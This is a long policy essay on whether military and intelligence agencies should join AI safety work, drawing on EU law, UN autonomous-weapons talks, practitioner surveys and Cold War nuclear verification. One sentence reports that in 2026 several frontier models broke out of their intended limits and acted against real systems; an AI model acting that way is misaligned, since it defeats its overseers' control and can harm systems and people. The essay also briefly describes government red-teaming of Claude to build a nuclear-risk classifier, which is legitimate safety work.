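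At the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to such negotiations, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons.

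The conference instead gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft a text. States will decide only after that whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. The Brazilian ambassador explained the pace by saying that diplomats "are very slow", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

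This result weakens one of the EU's reasons for exempting military AI. The EU left the subject to international law, but the states that write international law have put off any binding rule specific to autonomous weapons until at least 2028. Existing laws of war still forbid attacks on civilians, even when software picks the target, but they contain no rules on how an army should test an AI system or how much a commander may rely on one.

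### Who speaks for China

China attends most of these meetings and usually sends civilians to speak. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, represented it at Bletchley, and Zhang Guoqing, a vice-premier, went to Paris. China nominated Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, to the advisory panel for the first International AI Safety Report. Ambassador Tan Jian spoke for China at the first REAIM summit. In October 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, called for more cooperation on arms control at the UN, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). China had no part in drafting the Council of Europe's convention.

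None of these people is a soldier, but the PLA may still have been present, because delegations can include unannounced military advisers. The PLA also discusses AI with foreigners at the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, an annual defence conference that Chinese military institutions help to run. The United States mostly sends diplomats too, and its State Department, not the Pentagon, launched the political declaration on military AI.

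Whether a civilian's signature binds the military matters more. The PLA doesn't answer to the foreign ministry, so a text that Chinese diplomats endorse is weak evidence of what Chinese commanders will do. China's position on autonomous weapons also barely restricts its military. China has said it would support a ban on them, but in a 2018 paper it defined them so narrowly that only weapons that can't be stopped once launched would count, and few armies would want those.

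### One model sold to a hospital and an army

Suppose a company sells the same general-purpose model to a hospital in Madrid and to the Spanish army. The hospital uses it in software that recommends treatments, and the army uses it in software that searches drone video for targets.

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models apply to any such model sold in the EU. According to the European Commission, the developer must document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the law presumes that the model could pose "systemic risks", and the developer must also test it, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The military exemption mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models, so a developer that also sells its model to the army still has these duties.

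Different rules apply to the two pieces of software built on the model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists medical devices among the products for which an AI system can count as high-risk. If the hospital's software needs an outside assessment under medical-device law, its maker must also meet the AI Act's standards for accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The hospital must then follow the instructions, monitor the software and put a trained person in charge of it. These duties have not yet taken effect for medical products, and the Commission may waive some of them where medical-device law already gives equal protection.

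The EU AI Act does not apply to an army's software while it is used only for military purposes. If the army lends the software out to search for flood survivors, the Act applies to that use, and whoever runs the search must make sure the software complies.

| Rules | Hospital's use | Army's use |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties on the model's developer | Apply | Still apply, because the model is on the EU market |
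| EU duties on the finished software | Apply once in force, if high-risk | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Applies once it binds Spain | None |
| REAIM principles | None | Voluntary; Spain has endorsed them |
| Laws of war | None in ordinary care | Apply |

If the company sold both customers the same finished product, it would have to meet the civilian rules for it, but the Act would not cover the army's military use of it. Vogiatzoglou expects suppliers who serve both markets to need two versions, though she doubts that a version made only to avoid the Act would be profitable. An army that buys off the shelf may therefore get software that has passed civilian checks, but it would learn little from those checks about how well the software distinguishes a tractor from a tank.

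### What the exemptions buy

SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the treaty's exemptions as the usual concessions needed to satisfy many nations. The American signature in 2024 supports this. The United States had also sought exemptions for private companies, and it would hardly have signed a treaty that gave a European body a say over the Pentagon. But narrowing an agreement doesn't guarantee signatures. Both great powers declined to sign the 2026 REAIM document, even though it was voluntary, omitted nuclear weapons and let states withhold sensitive information.

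The need for secrecy is also a serious argument, because an army that published the known weaknesses of its targeting software would reveal them to its enemies. That justifies keeping inspections confidential, but not forgoing them. The EU already requires the makers of AI for law enforcement and migration to register it in a part of the EU's database that supervisors can see but the public can't.

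The best argument for exempting defence is that European law can't bind the PLA or the Pentagon, so ending the exemption would restrain only Europe's own armies. In the race models, a state that takes more care than its rival loses ground. Rivalry also weakens the rules that militaries write for themselves. In 2023 NATO began work on a certification standard to keep its AI projects in line with international law. By its 2025 summit, as Kraus reports, it wanted to put new technology to use within 24 months and accepted some procedural risk to "win the technology adoption race". An outside regulator might have been slower to accept that risk.

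Great-power rivalry is a much weaker reason to exempt intelligence services that watch people at home or at the border than to exempt armed forces. Requiring a European security service to show that its face-recognition software works gives no foreign army an advantage. The Council of Europe's convention at least separates the two, excluding defence completely and national security only on stated conditions. The AI Act gives both the same exemption.

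## Arguments for and against bringing the agencies in

Legal exemptions determine which rules the agencies must obey, but not whether civilians working on AI safety should seek the agencies out. People in the field were arguing about that years before ChatGPT. In 2018, Jade Leung and Seth Baum debated in *The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy* whether people like themselves should engage with American defence and national security officials. Leung studied relations between technology companies and governments at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, had a background in nuclear weapons policy.

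Baum was responding to a common fear that officials who are told AI could take over the world will want it for themselves. He replied that officials had already seen the idea in the headlines and mostly dismissed it as unlikely or too distant to worry about. So he talked to them about AI that behaves unpredictably and causes unintended harm, a warning that also applies to self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. He found them receptive, especially about nuclear weapons. For example, the new American stealth bomber was to have the option of flying without a crew, but Baum said planners expected to keep people on board for nuclear missions.

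Leung wanted much more caution, though not silence. She thought the agencies were better able to acquire or build powerful AI than people assumed. She also saw no precedent for the agencies absorbing a warning about long-term risk, and many for them treating new information as a way to gain military advantage. Baum said that agencies contain very different people and that outsiders should get to know the thoughtful ones. Leung doubted that outsiders could identify them, or that a warning would pass up the ranks intact to someone with the power to act on it.

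Their views were closer than this suggests. Leung granted that an official with no interest in risk will ignore a warning about it. But some warnings, such as a test showing that a model can hack, also describe a capability that an agency might want.

### What the agencies could contribute

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how an agency shared its knowledge of threats with the company. Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the American weapons laboratories, spent a year in a secure setting trying to get dangerous answers from Anthropic's Claude models. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written at a classification level that allowed them to share it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. On hundreds of artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 percent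 of the worrying ones and raised no false alarms.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute (a research group critical of the AI industry), called this security theatre. According to the institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear*, she argues that if Claude never saw nuclear secrets in training, the classifier has nothing to protect. But a model might also help someone build a weapon by collecting and explaining scattered public facts, and a list of warning signs could catch that.

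The stronger objection is that the classifier was tested under easier conditions than it faces in real use. The test's figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were worrying. Such conversations are rare in real use, so even with a low rate of false alarms, the false alarms could far outnumber the real cases. Once in use, the classifier did flag harmless conversations about news from the Middle East, though a later review step cleared them.

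Companies also want help against spies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that AI companies face attackers backed by foreign states but see little classified intelligence about them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says companies may eventually need advice from their own countries' intelligence agencies to keep such attackers out. This help would come with vetting and physical security strict enough to hurt recruitment and slow research.

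Another argument is that the agencies will use AI whatever civilians do. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls this use inevitable and says it has already begun, which she sees as a reason for oversight. She wants Congress to regulate high-risk national security AI with a law like the one on covert action, or at least to require reports on it. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, likewise wants safeguards to cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases. This argument supports making agencies obey rules, but not letting them test civilian models.

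Supporters also point to the agencies' experience of dealing with enemies. American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together on verification and nuclear safety, and no civilian AI institute has a comparable record. However, inspectors may have less to count with AI than they did with warheads.

Some people in online forums about AI safety want the Pentagon to fund safety research or do it itself. They reason that companies can't spend the same money on both safety and their next model, so demands for more safety make them hostile, while public funding costs them nothing. One participant pointed to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works on weapons of mass destruction and has a budget of roughly $3 billion a year, and guessed that persuading fewer than ten well-placed people could multiply spending on AI safety tenfold.

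Others reply that safety is hard to add to a finished model, so the researchers need to work alongside the developers. They also worry that an expensive project could achieve nothing, or that a clumsy briefing could turn a whole department against AI safety. At least one fears an AI controlled by an army as much as an uncontrolled one.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) accepts that private companies may be unable to make very powerful AI safe, but warns that a careless government project could do more damage than leaving things as they are. It cites a congressional commission that in 2024 urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AI that matches people at every mental task. Money approved for that purpose would mostly go toward faster development, which is roughly what Leung feared.

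### What the agencies could damage

Involving the agencies may make safety findings secret too. Trump's June 2026 order told the NSA and two civilian bodies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. Later that month, the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) referred to reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's civilian testing centre, had been ordered to stop publishing its results. The timing suggests a link to the classified process but doesn't prove one. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but didn't say which companies had joined the government's voluntary testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

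Secrecy can also make the agencies worse at judging danger. Deeks argues that it encourages sloppiness and groupthink, and that AI adds a second layer of opacity, since even officials inside the agencies may not understand why a system recommends what it does. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* counts secrecy among the main causes of Cold War panics such as the missile gap.

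As a remedy, Deeks would show secrets to more people who can keep them, such as congressional committees, inspectors general and allied governments.

A case from late 2026 offers some support to both sides. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. The news alarmed the NSA, and the administration asked the companies to pause that work, but it is unclear whether all of them did.

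An intelligence agency heard a warning, and the government responded by asking companies to stop. Baum would have expected this call for restraint more than Leung would. But the matter stayed secret for months, and VandeHei likened the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". It is also unclear from the request whether the NSA was pursuing the same mathematics itself.

Foreigners have particular reason to ask that question, given the NSA's record in civilian encryption standards. A Chinese official is unlikely to trust a safety finding from an agency whose job includes spying on China. At home, though, the agencies' involvement may increase trust. Some forum participants value military involvement mainly for its legitimacy, since a general's warning may persuade people who would ignore a professor's.

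The remaining objection is that once the agencies are involved, "safety" comes to mean beating rival countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that politicians who equate leadership in AI with national security have a "nearly irresistible argument" against regulation, because an ordinary policy choice starts to look like a question of national survival.

### Khlaaf and West on lowered standards

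Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, colleagues at the AI Now Institute, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that the civilian language of AI safety has helped to lower the standards militaries set for themselves.

Their standard comes from Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped found the numerical study of risk. Starr held that engineers should estimate how likely an accident is and how many people it would kill, and that society should decide through its institutions how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks of daily life. He thought that letting experts make the decision too was a sign of an autocratic society.

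Once a limit exists, engineers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular system is safe enough for a specific use and setting. On one standard scale, the limit for a protective system ranges from one failure in every ten times it is needed, at the lowest level, to one in 10,000 at the highest.

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of keeping the words and dropping the content:

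- Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to set targets, whereas a safety case should show that a system meets a target derived from what society will accept.
- Companies promise that a model won't "cause large-scale catastrophe" without defining catastrophe or giving a probability.
- "Red-teaming" once meant a staged attack to test an organisation's defences. In AI it means prompting a model for harmful answers.
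- Developers offer scores on general tests as evidence of fitness for war, although aviation regulators certify a specific aircraft design and never vehicles in general.

Officials who recognise the vocabulary may then approve systems with only "a veneer of safety". The paper's main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate general-purpose AI models for defence. It looked at general capabilities instead of starting from established safety practice, and ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Khlaaf and Myers West also describe Israeli software that estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data, without accounting for phones that were off or children who had none. They want legislatures, courts and civil society to agree on limits for AI, and militaries to keep testing each system against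 the requirements of its actual use.

They are convincing about the vocabulary but less so about its effects, because they don't identify a system that would have failed an older test and passed under a new definition. A military in a hurry also has little use for a redefined safety case if it openly accepts the risk. The Pentagon said in its AI strategy of January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026).

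The nuclear precedent also supports Khlaaf and Myers West's argument less clearly than they suggest. The American regulator published its safety goals for nuclear power plants in 1983, about 25 years after the country's first commercial plant opened. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that agreeing on limits can take decades, and AI developers need some way of testing models in the meantime.

They also treat companies and AI safety organisations as one camp that wants faster military adoption. Yet in the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow development.

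Part of the argument is also out of date. The paper calls worries about what models might do on their own speculative, but in July and August 2026 several frontier models broke out of their intended limits and acted against real systems. A safety case for target-recognition software covers the task the software performs, but a general-purpose model might also act outside any assigned task, and capability tests help show what it might do. Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge that such tests can be constructive when evaluators run them systematically.

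Some proposals borrow from older practice. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation. Developers would write a "national security case" before releasing a model and report any later event that weakened a claim in the case. The government could then order changes. This would still fall short of what Khlaaf and Myers West want unless somebody also set a limit on acceptable risk.

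The paper makes a good case against letting AI companies write the military's tests. It also, perhaps unintentionally, supports bringing the agencies in, because armed forces have decades of experience in safety engineering that most AI developers lack.

### What practitioners think

There is some survey evidence on how officials respond to warnings about AI. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed people with national security experience. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 people found through professional networks and recommendations, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July. Of these, 87 percent had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. Nearly half of that group had served in the Pentagon and about a fifth in the intelligence agencies. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers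 of advanced AI, supported the project.

The survey had more than 70 questions, on threats, forecasts, military uses and policy. These were among the main results:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Top three AI threats to US national security | Misuse by adversaries 72%, disinformation 51%, people gradually ceding control to AI 39% |
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; middle half of answers from 15% to 75% |
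| Should only humans decide to use nuclear weapons? | 96% yes |
| Should lethal autonomy without human authorisation be off limits? | 56% yes |
| Speed or safety in AI development? | Speed 29%, balance 38%, safety 32% |
| Should the US pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons? | 61% yes, 10% no |
| Effect of AI on the risk of US–China escalation | Increases it 54%, reduces it 7% |

Baum could point to the second row, which shows that the respondents take loss of control seriously. So did Steve Kelly of the same think tank, who told an audience of AI researchers and policy specialists in *National Security & Defense* (Kelly, 2025) that governments must plan for it. Leung could point to the first row, where the leading threat is what adversaries might do.

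Neither could rely heavily on the survey. The researchers acknowledge that people who spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about AI risk probably worry about it more than their colleagues do. The survey's foreword also makes the results sound firmer than they are. It says that a majority put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable, but that majority is 61 percent of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, or about 34 of the 111. It also reports a preference for safety over speed, but the difference is only about three people.

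None of the questions covered whether security agencies should join civilian safety work, but some answers are relevant. Most respondents thought testing would be effective against catastrophic risks, but many added that the government lacks the expertise to test AI without relying on the companies that sell it. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. These doubts weaken the case for using agencies as testers, and also Leung's belief in their competence, but they don't apply to the agencies' knowledge of threats. International coordination came last among the ways to reduce catastrophic risk, so even people who want arms control for AI doubt how much agreements can achieve.

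### What each side predicts

If the supporters are right, the record should contain

- dangers that civilians fixed because an agency told them where to look;
- specialists from rival states who kept cooperating on safety or verification when relations between their governments were bad;
- agencies that accepted limits on their own use of a technology once they understood its dangers;
- government-funded safety research that companies then put to use.

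If the opponents are right, it should contain

- findings that were public until an agency became involved;
- weaknesses that an agency kept for its own use or planted, and users abroad who stopped trusting its advice;
- official safety tests that mainly measure how useful a model is or how far it is ahead of China's;
- warnings that led to larger weapons programmes instead of limits.

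## Nuclear weapons: rival laboratories that worked together on verification and safety

People who want security agencies to help with AI safety often cite nuclear history. During the Cold War, American weapons scientists and intelligence officers helped verify agreements with the Soviet Union, and American officials shared knowledge with the Soviets about at least one way to keep their weapons under control. These cases are encouraging because the two sides were at least as hostile as the United States and China are now. But they involve missiles, bombs and test sites that governments owned, so we may not learn much from them about software that companies own.

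### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), the type of rocket that soon launched Sputnik. American intelligence agencies then had to predict how many of these missiles the Soviet Union would build. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country and hadn't found an ICBM outside the test range. So the analysts worked out what Soviet factories could produce if the leadership made missiles a priority. Their secret joint estimates changed like this:

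| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to fire |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 in 1960; 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| August 1960 | By mid-1961: 200 (Air Force), 150 (CIA), 50 (Army and Navy) |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 |

The actual number in September 1961 was four.

The 1960 figures match each service's interests fairly closely. The Air Force, which would operate America's ICBMs, gave the highest number, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Nobody could disprove any of the figures, because there might be missiles in places the U-2 hadn't flown over. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, but he couldn't publish the photographs without admitting that American planes were flying over Soviet territory. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap and won the 1960 election.

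Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in May 1960, which ended the flights. That August, the first successful Corona satellite dropped a capsule of film by parachute, and an American aircraft caught it in mid-air near Hawaii. This mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. After several more missions, the analysts had checked most of the suspected missile sites and found very few missiles. The first Soviet ICBM was hard to hide because it was about 30 metres long, travelled by rail and needed an enormous launch pad.

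The intelligence agencies that produced the bad estimates also produced the good one that corrected them. The main difference was that they now had a much better camera.

Correcting the estimate didn't stop the American build-up. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced that the United States was well ahead, partly to call Khrushchev's bluff. The next year Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for the weakness this had exposed. The satellites were more useful later, when the two governments wanted limits. In their 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defences, each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification, including satellites.

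### The quarrel over a 150-kiloton limit

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified it for 16 years, mainly because they couldn't agree on how to check compliance. Satellites could count missile sites, but they couldn't measure the power of an underground explosion.

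From a distance, seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from the earthquake waves it sends out. They measure a magnitude m and convert it to a yield Y, in kilotons, with a formula of the form

m = a + b log₁₀Y

The values of a and b depend on the rock under the test site. The hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the energy, while the older, colder rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, carries it well. Commonly used values are a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for Nevada, and a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for Semipalatinsk. With these values, a Soviet test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons has a magnitude of about 6.08. Using the Nevada formula for that magnitude gives a yield of about 465 kilotons, more than three times the limit.

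American officials corrected for the difference, but many seismologists thought the correction was too small. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, while its critics said the same data showed no cheating. More recordings from far away couldn't settle the dispute, so somebody had to study the rock near the Soviet site or measure a Soviet explosion from close by.

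### Environmentalists in Kazakhstan

An American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), took up joint verification before the weapons laboratories did. Its physicist Thomas Cochran was originally trying to expose secret American tests. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), he describes using a weapons physicist's deliberately blurred graph to work out how many secret tests there had been. He realised that seismic stations outside the Nevada Test Site could detect others. Nobody would fund a project that monitored only the United States, so a colleague suggested monitoring the Soviet Union as well.

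The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had stopped Soviet testing in August 1985. The Reagan administration called this propaganda and said nobody could verify it. In May 1986 Cochran presented his plan at a Moscow workshop that the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Gorbachev, had helped organise. Velikhov signed an agreement with the NRDC on behalf of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. He didn't yet have all the permissions he needed, and according to Cochran he never got them.

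By early July the Americans had 20 tons of equipment in Moscow but no permission to take it near the test site. To get permission, Cochran and Velikhov signed a memorandum saying that the project didn't need to record nuclear weapons tests. The Americans then set up their first instruments about 180 kilometres from the site.

*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) describes three permanent stations, each with seismometers in holes 100 metres deep, away from noise at the surface. They recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally use, because small explosions show up better at those frequencies. A Norwegian recording from 1979 shows only a distant earthquake at low frequencies, but at higher ones a Soviet nuclear test of just half a kiloton stands out clearly. The scientists also set off chemical explosions near both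 test sites to learn how well the rock carried the waves, information that had been missing from the dispute over yields.

The American government was less welcoming than the Soviet one. Cochran recalls that Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, refused to let Soviet scientists have visas unless they first listened to a presentation on a different measuring method that the weapons laboratories preferred. The Soviet seismologists did not reach Nevada until 1988.

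The House of Representatives voted in August 1986 to stop American tests above 1 kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate agreed six years later. Von Hippel and colleagues credit the Soviet display of openness with a "dramatic impact" on the House. They took part in the project, so they may overstate its effect, and Gorbachev also had political reasons for wanting Americans to see it. But the project did show that the Soviet Union would let foreigners put instruments near its main test site. After a few years Congress moved the work to the Air Force, which paid the same civilian scientists to continue it.

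### The Joint Verification Experiment

While the environmentalists' project went on, the two governments were looking for an official answer. In 1987, weapons scientists from both countries joined the diplomats in Geneva, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. They proposed that each country explode a bomb at its own test site and that both countries measure each explosion to compare methods. The foreign ministers signed the agreement in Moscow on 30 May 1988.

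The Americans wanted to use a method called CORRTEX, developed at Los Alamos. It works as follows:

- Engineers drill a second hole beside the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it.
- When the bomb explodes, the shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable, making it shorter and shorter.
- Electrical pulses sent along the cable show how much of it is left at each instant, and so how fast the shock is moving.
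- A bigger explosion drives a faster shock, so scientists who know the type of rock can calculate the yield.

The calculation uses the distance between bomb and cable, so the second hole has to be straight. In the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2007), Wade, then the most senior official in the Department of Energy's weapons programme, recalls that the hole at Semipalatinsk had to be 30 metres from the bomb. The Soviet side said it couldn't drill one straight enough. The Americans didn't believe it, but the Soviet drillers produced a crooked hole. The Americans then offered to drill it themselves. Wade expected this to end the talks, because it meant letting an American crew work at one of the most secret places in the Soviet Union, but the Soviet side agreed. The equipment filled about five giant cargo planes, and Wade put the cost at about $12 million.

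Both governments worried that the instruments would reveal more than the yield, because measurements taken very close to an explosion can show something about how the bomb works. Negotiators had already worked on this problem for a 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions. Under its rules, the visitors would bring two identical sets of equipment, and the hosts could take everything apart and choose which set the visitors would use. That made it much harder to hide a spying device in the equipment.

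Hiding a spy in the delegation was easier. Wade says that the Soviet group in Nevada included officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, and that the American delegation had "appropriate people" too. In a group photograph taken after a Las Vegas magic show, he could pick out two KGB men at the back, trying to keep their faces out of the picture. The Americans had known little about Soviet weapons scientists, and after meeting them concluded that they were better than expected and that "we ought to worry more".

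The experiment helped both verification and espionage, and the two governments went ahead knowing that it would. This suggests that intelligence officers are hard to keep out of such work, but that their presence need not ruin it.

The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August 1988 and the one at Semipalatinsk in September. The two sides had planned a yield of 100 to 150 kilotons for each. CORRTEX worked at both sites. Cochran has heard from seismologists that their own, less intrusive measurements were more accurate, though he isn't sure they are right. If they are, the expensive hole was more useful politically than scientifically.

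In 1990 the two countries agreed on new rules that let each measure the other's larger tests up close and use seismic stations on the other's territory. The US Senate then approved the treaty, which the Americans had argued about for 16 years, by 98 votes to none, and it took effect that December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October, so the Americans never measured a Soviet test under the treaty.

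The personal contacts proved more useful than the treaty. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, became Russia's atomic energy minister a few years later. When the Soviet Union collapsed, its weapons laboratories couldn't pay their staff, and American scientists went to help them guard their plutonium and uranium. Wade thinks this would have been much harder if the two groups had never met. At a workshop in 1991, the physicist Thomas Neff suggested to Mikhailov that Russia sell the uranium from its surplus warheads as reactor fuel. Von Hippel and colleagues report that the resulting deal used up 500 tons of this uranium, from roughly 20,000 warheads, and supplied about half the fuel for American nuclear power plants for two decades.

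### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In 1960 the physicist Harold Agnew visited a NATO base in Europe and saw a single American sentry guarding nuclear-armed planes that had foreign crews. He pushed for these locks, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe.

The United States also wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks, since a rogue Soviet officer could start a war as easily as an American one. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon lawyer, gave a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan that described how the United States was guarding against unauthorised use. Officials hoped Soviet experts would take note. The Soviet Union did later put locks on its weapons, though it is hard to know how much the speech influenced this.

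Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) why the United States shared this sort of technology with some rivals and not others. His answer depends on how complicated the technology is. For a simple device, a competent rival needs little more than the idea, which can be shared in a speech that gives away very little. Much of the knowledge needed to build a complicated device is tacit, meaning that engineers learn it by practice and can't easily write it down. They have to teach it in person, and may reveal how their own weapons work in the process. Ding argues that such teaching happens only when scientists on both sides already know each other well enough to judge what they can safely say.

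He compares four cases:

| Country | Technology | Contact between scientists | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Simple early locks | Slight | Shared the idea |
| Russia, from 1994 | Complex safety and security systems | Close | Worked on them together |
| China, 1990s | Modern locks built into the warhead | Recent and restricted | Withheld them |
| Pakistan, around 2000 | Modern locks | Very little | Withheld them, but helped with basic security |

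Ding's explanation fits all four cases, but so does a simpler one based on relations between the countries. Russia in the 1990s was weak and wanted American help, while Washington suspected China of spying and worried about who controlled Pakistan. Bad relations could have blocked both the contact between scientists and the sharing. The two explanations are difficult to tell apart with only four cases.

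An earlier Chinese request offers some support for Ding. In 1982 Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links. The idea had been public for 20 years, so presumably they wanted the engineering. The Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't allow it, which Agnew thought very short-sighted. The legal reason looks weak. The treaty forbids giving anyone nuclear weapons or helping countries without them to get them, but China already had them and wanted help locking them.

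### How American and Chinese laboratories lost touch

Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and has visited China about 40 times. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), he traces the contacts to 1978, when a Chinese delegation toured American laboratories. The delegation included Yang Fujia, a physicist whose links to the Chinese weapons programme were little known. Yang spent the next 16 years arranging visits. In 1990 he brought five Americans to the test site, three of whom were associated with foreign intelligence analysis. According to the fuller version of Hecker's account from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the Chinese knew about these associations when they let the group in.

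In October 1994 Hecker visited the weapons laboratory in Mianyang, in south-west China. His hosts were candid about many things, but didn't mention that they were carrying out a nuclear test that week. He and his colleagues had already concluded that Chinese warheads relied on careful handling for safety. For example, the warheads didn't seem to be "one-point safe", which means that an accidental detonation of the explosives at any single point can't set off a significant nuclear explosion. The Chinese were interested in working on this. Russia may also have helped them with locks by then.

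The US government approved a cooperation programme, but the State Department excluded weapons safety and limited the work to non-proliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear materials. Officials from six government bodies supervised it. Many of them feared spying and were concerned about China's links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The best-known result was a demonstration of how to track and protect nuclear material, held at a civilian institute in Beijing in June 1998. Hecker had hoped that successes like this would lead to cooperation on more sensitive subjects.

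American and Chinese weapons laboratories lost the chance to keep working together in 1999, when a congressional committee under Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen the designs of America's most advanced warheads. Newspapers focused on Los Alamos, where the government fired a scientist, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged him with passing secrets to China, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

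A separate panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that Chinese spies had obtained classified information and that this had probably sped up China's work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to improve its own designs than to copy American ones. It also asked the government to weigh the possible safety benefits of contacts between the laboratories. In the uproar, few people in Washington paid attention to this request. American officials discouraged contact, and China's weapons laboratories cut it off.

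The attempt to restart the cooperation failed over the wording of a letter. In 2003 the general in charge of China's weapons programme asked for a letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons programme, tried for about two years to get officials to agree to this. They would accept "legal" but, after the Cox report, not "beneficial".

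Hecker has a stake in the matter, since Los Alamos was at the centre of the accusations and he had championed the programme. But he describes Lee's conduct as egregious and doesn't claim that cooperation made China's warheads safer. He credits the cooperation with better security at civilian sites, and thinks some of this spread to the military ones.

Some conversations continued outside government. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes workshops that Stanford University held between 2014 and 2020 with Chinese nuclear experts, including some from the weapons programme. To avoid giving away technology, participants discussed threats and what a security system must do, and left each country to build its own. They also discussed dirty bombs, smuggling and North Korea. The pandemic interrupted the workshops. The Nuclear Threat Initiative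 (NTI), an American non-profit, held a similar dialogue near Beijing in July 2026, but it says that official engagement on nuclear security has stopped (NTI, 2026).

Supporters of involving military and intelligence agencies in AI safety would predict that specialists keep cooperating when their governments fall out. In the Chinese case, academics and retired officials did, but the weapons laboratories did not. The Soviet case supports the prediction better, although the big experiment of 1988 took place while relations were improving quickly.

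### How far the comparison with AI holds

The satellites of 1961 could count missiles because missiles were large and stayed in one place. A trained AI model is a file that someone can copy to another building or country in a few hours, so an agreement to limit the number of models would be almost impossible to check.

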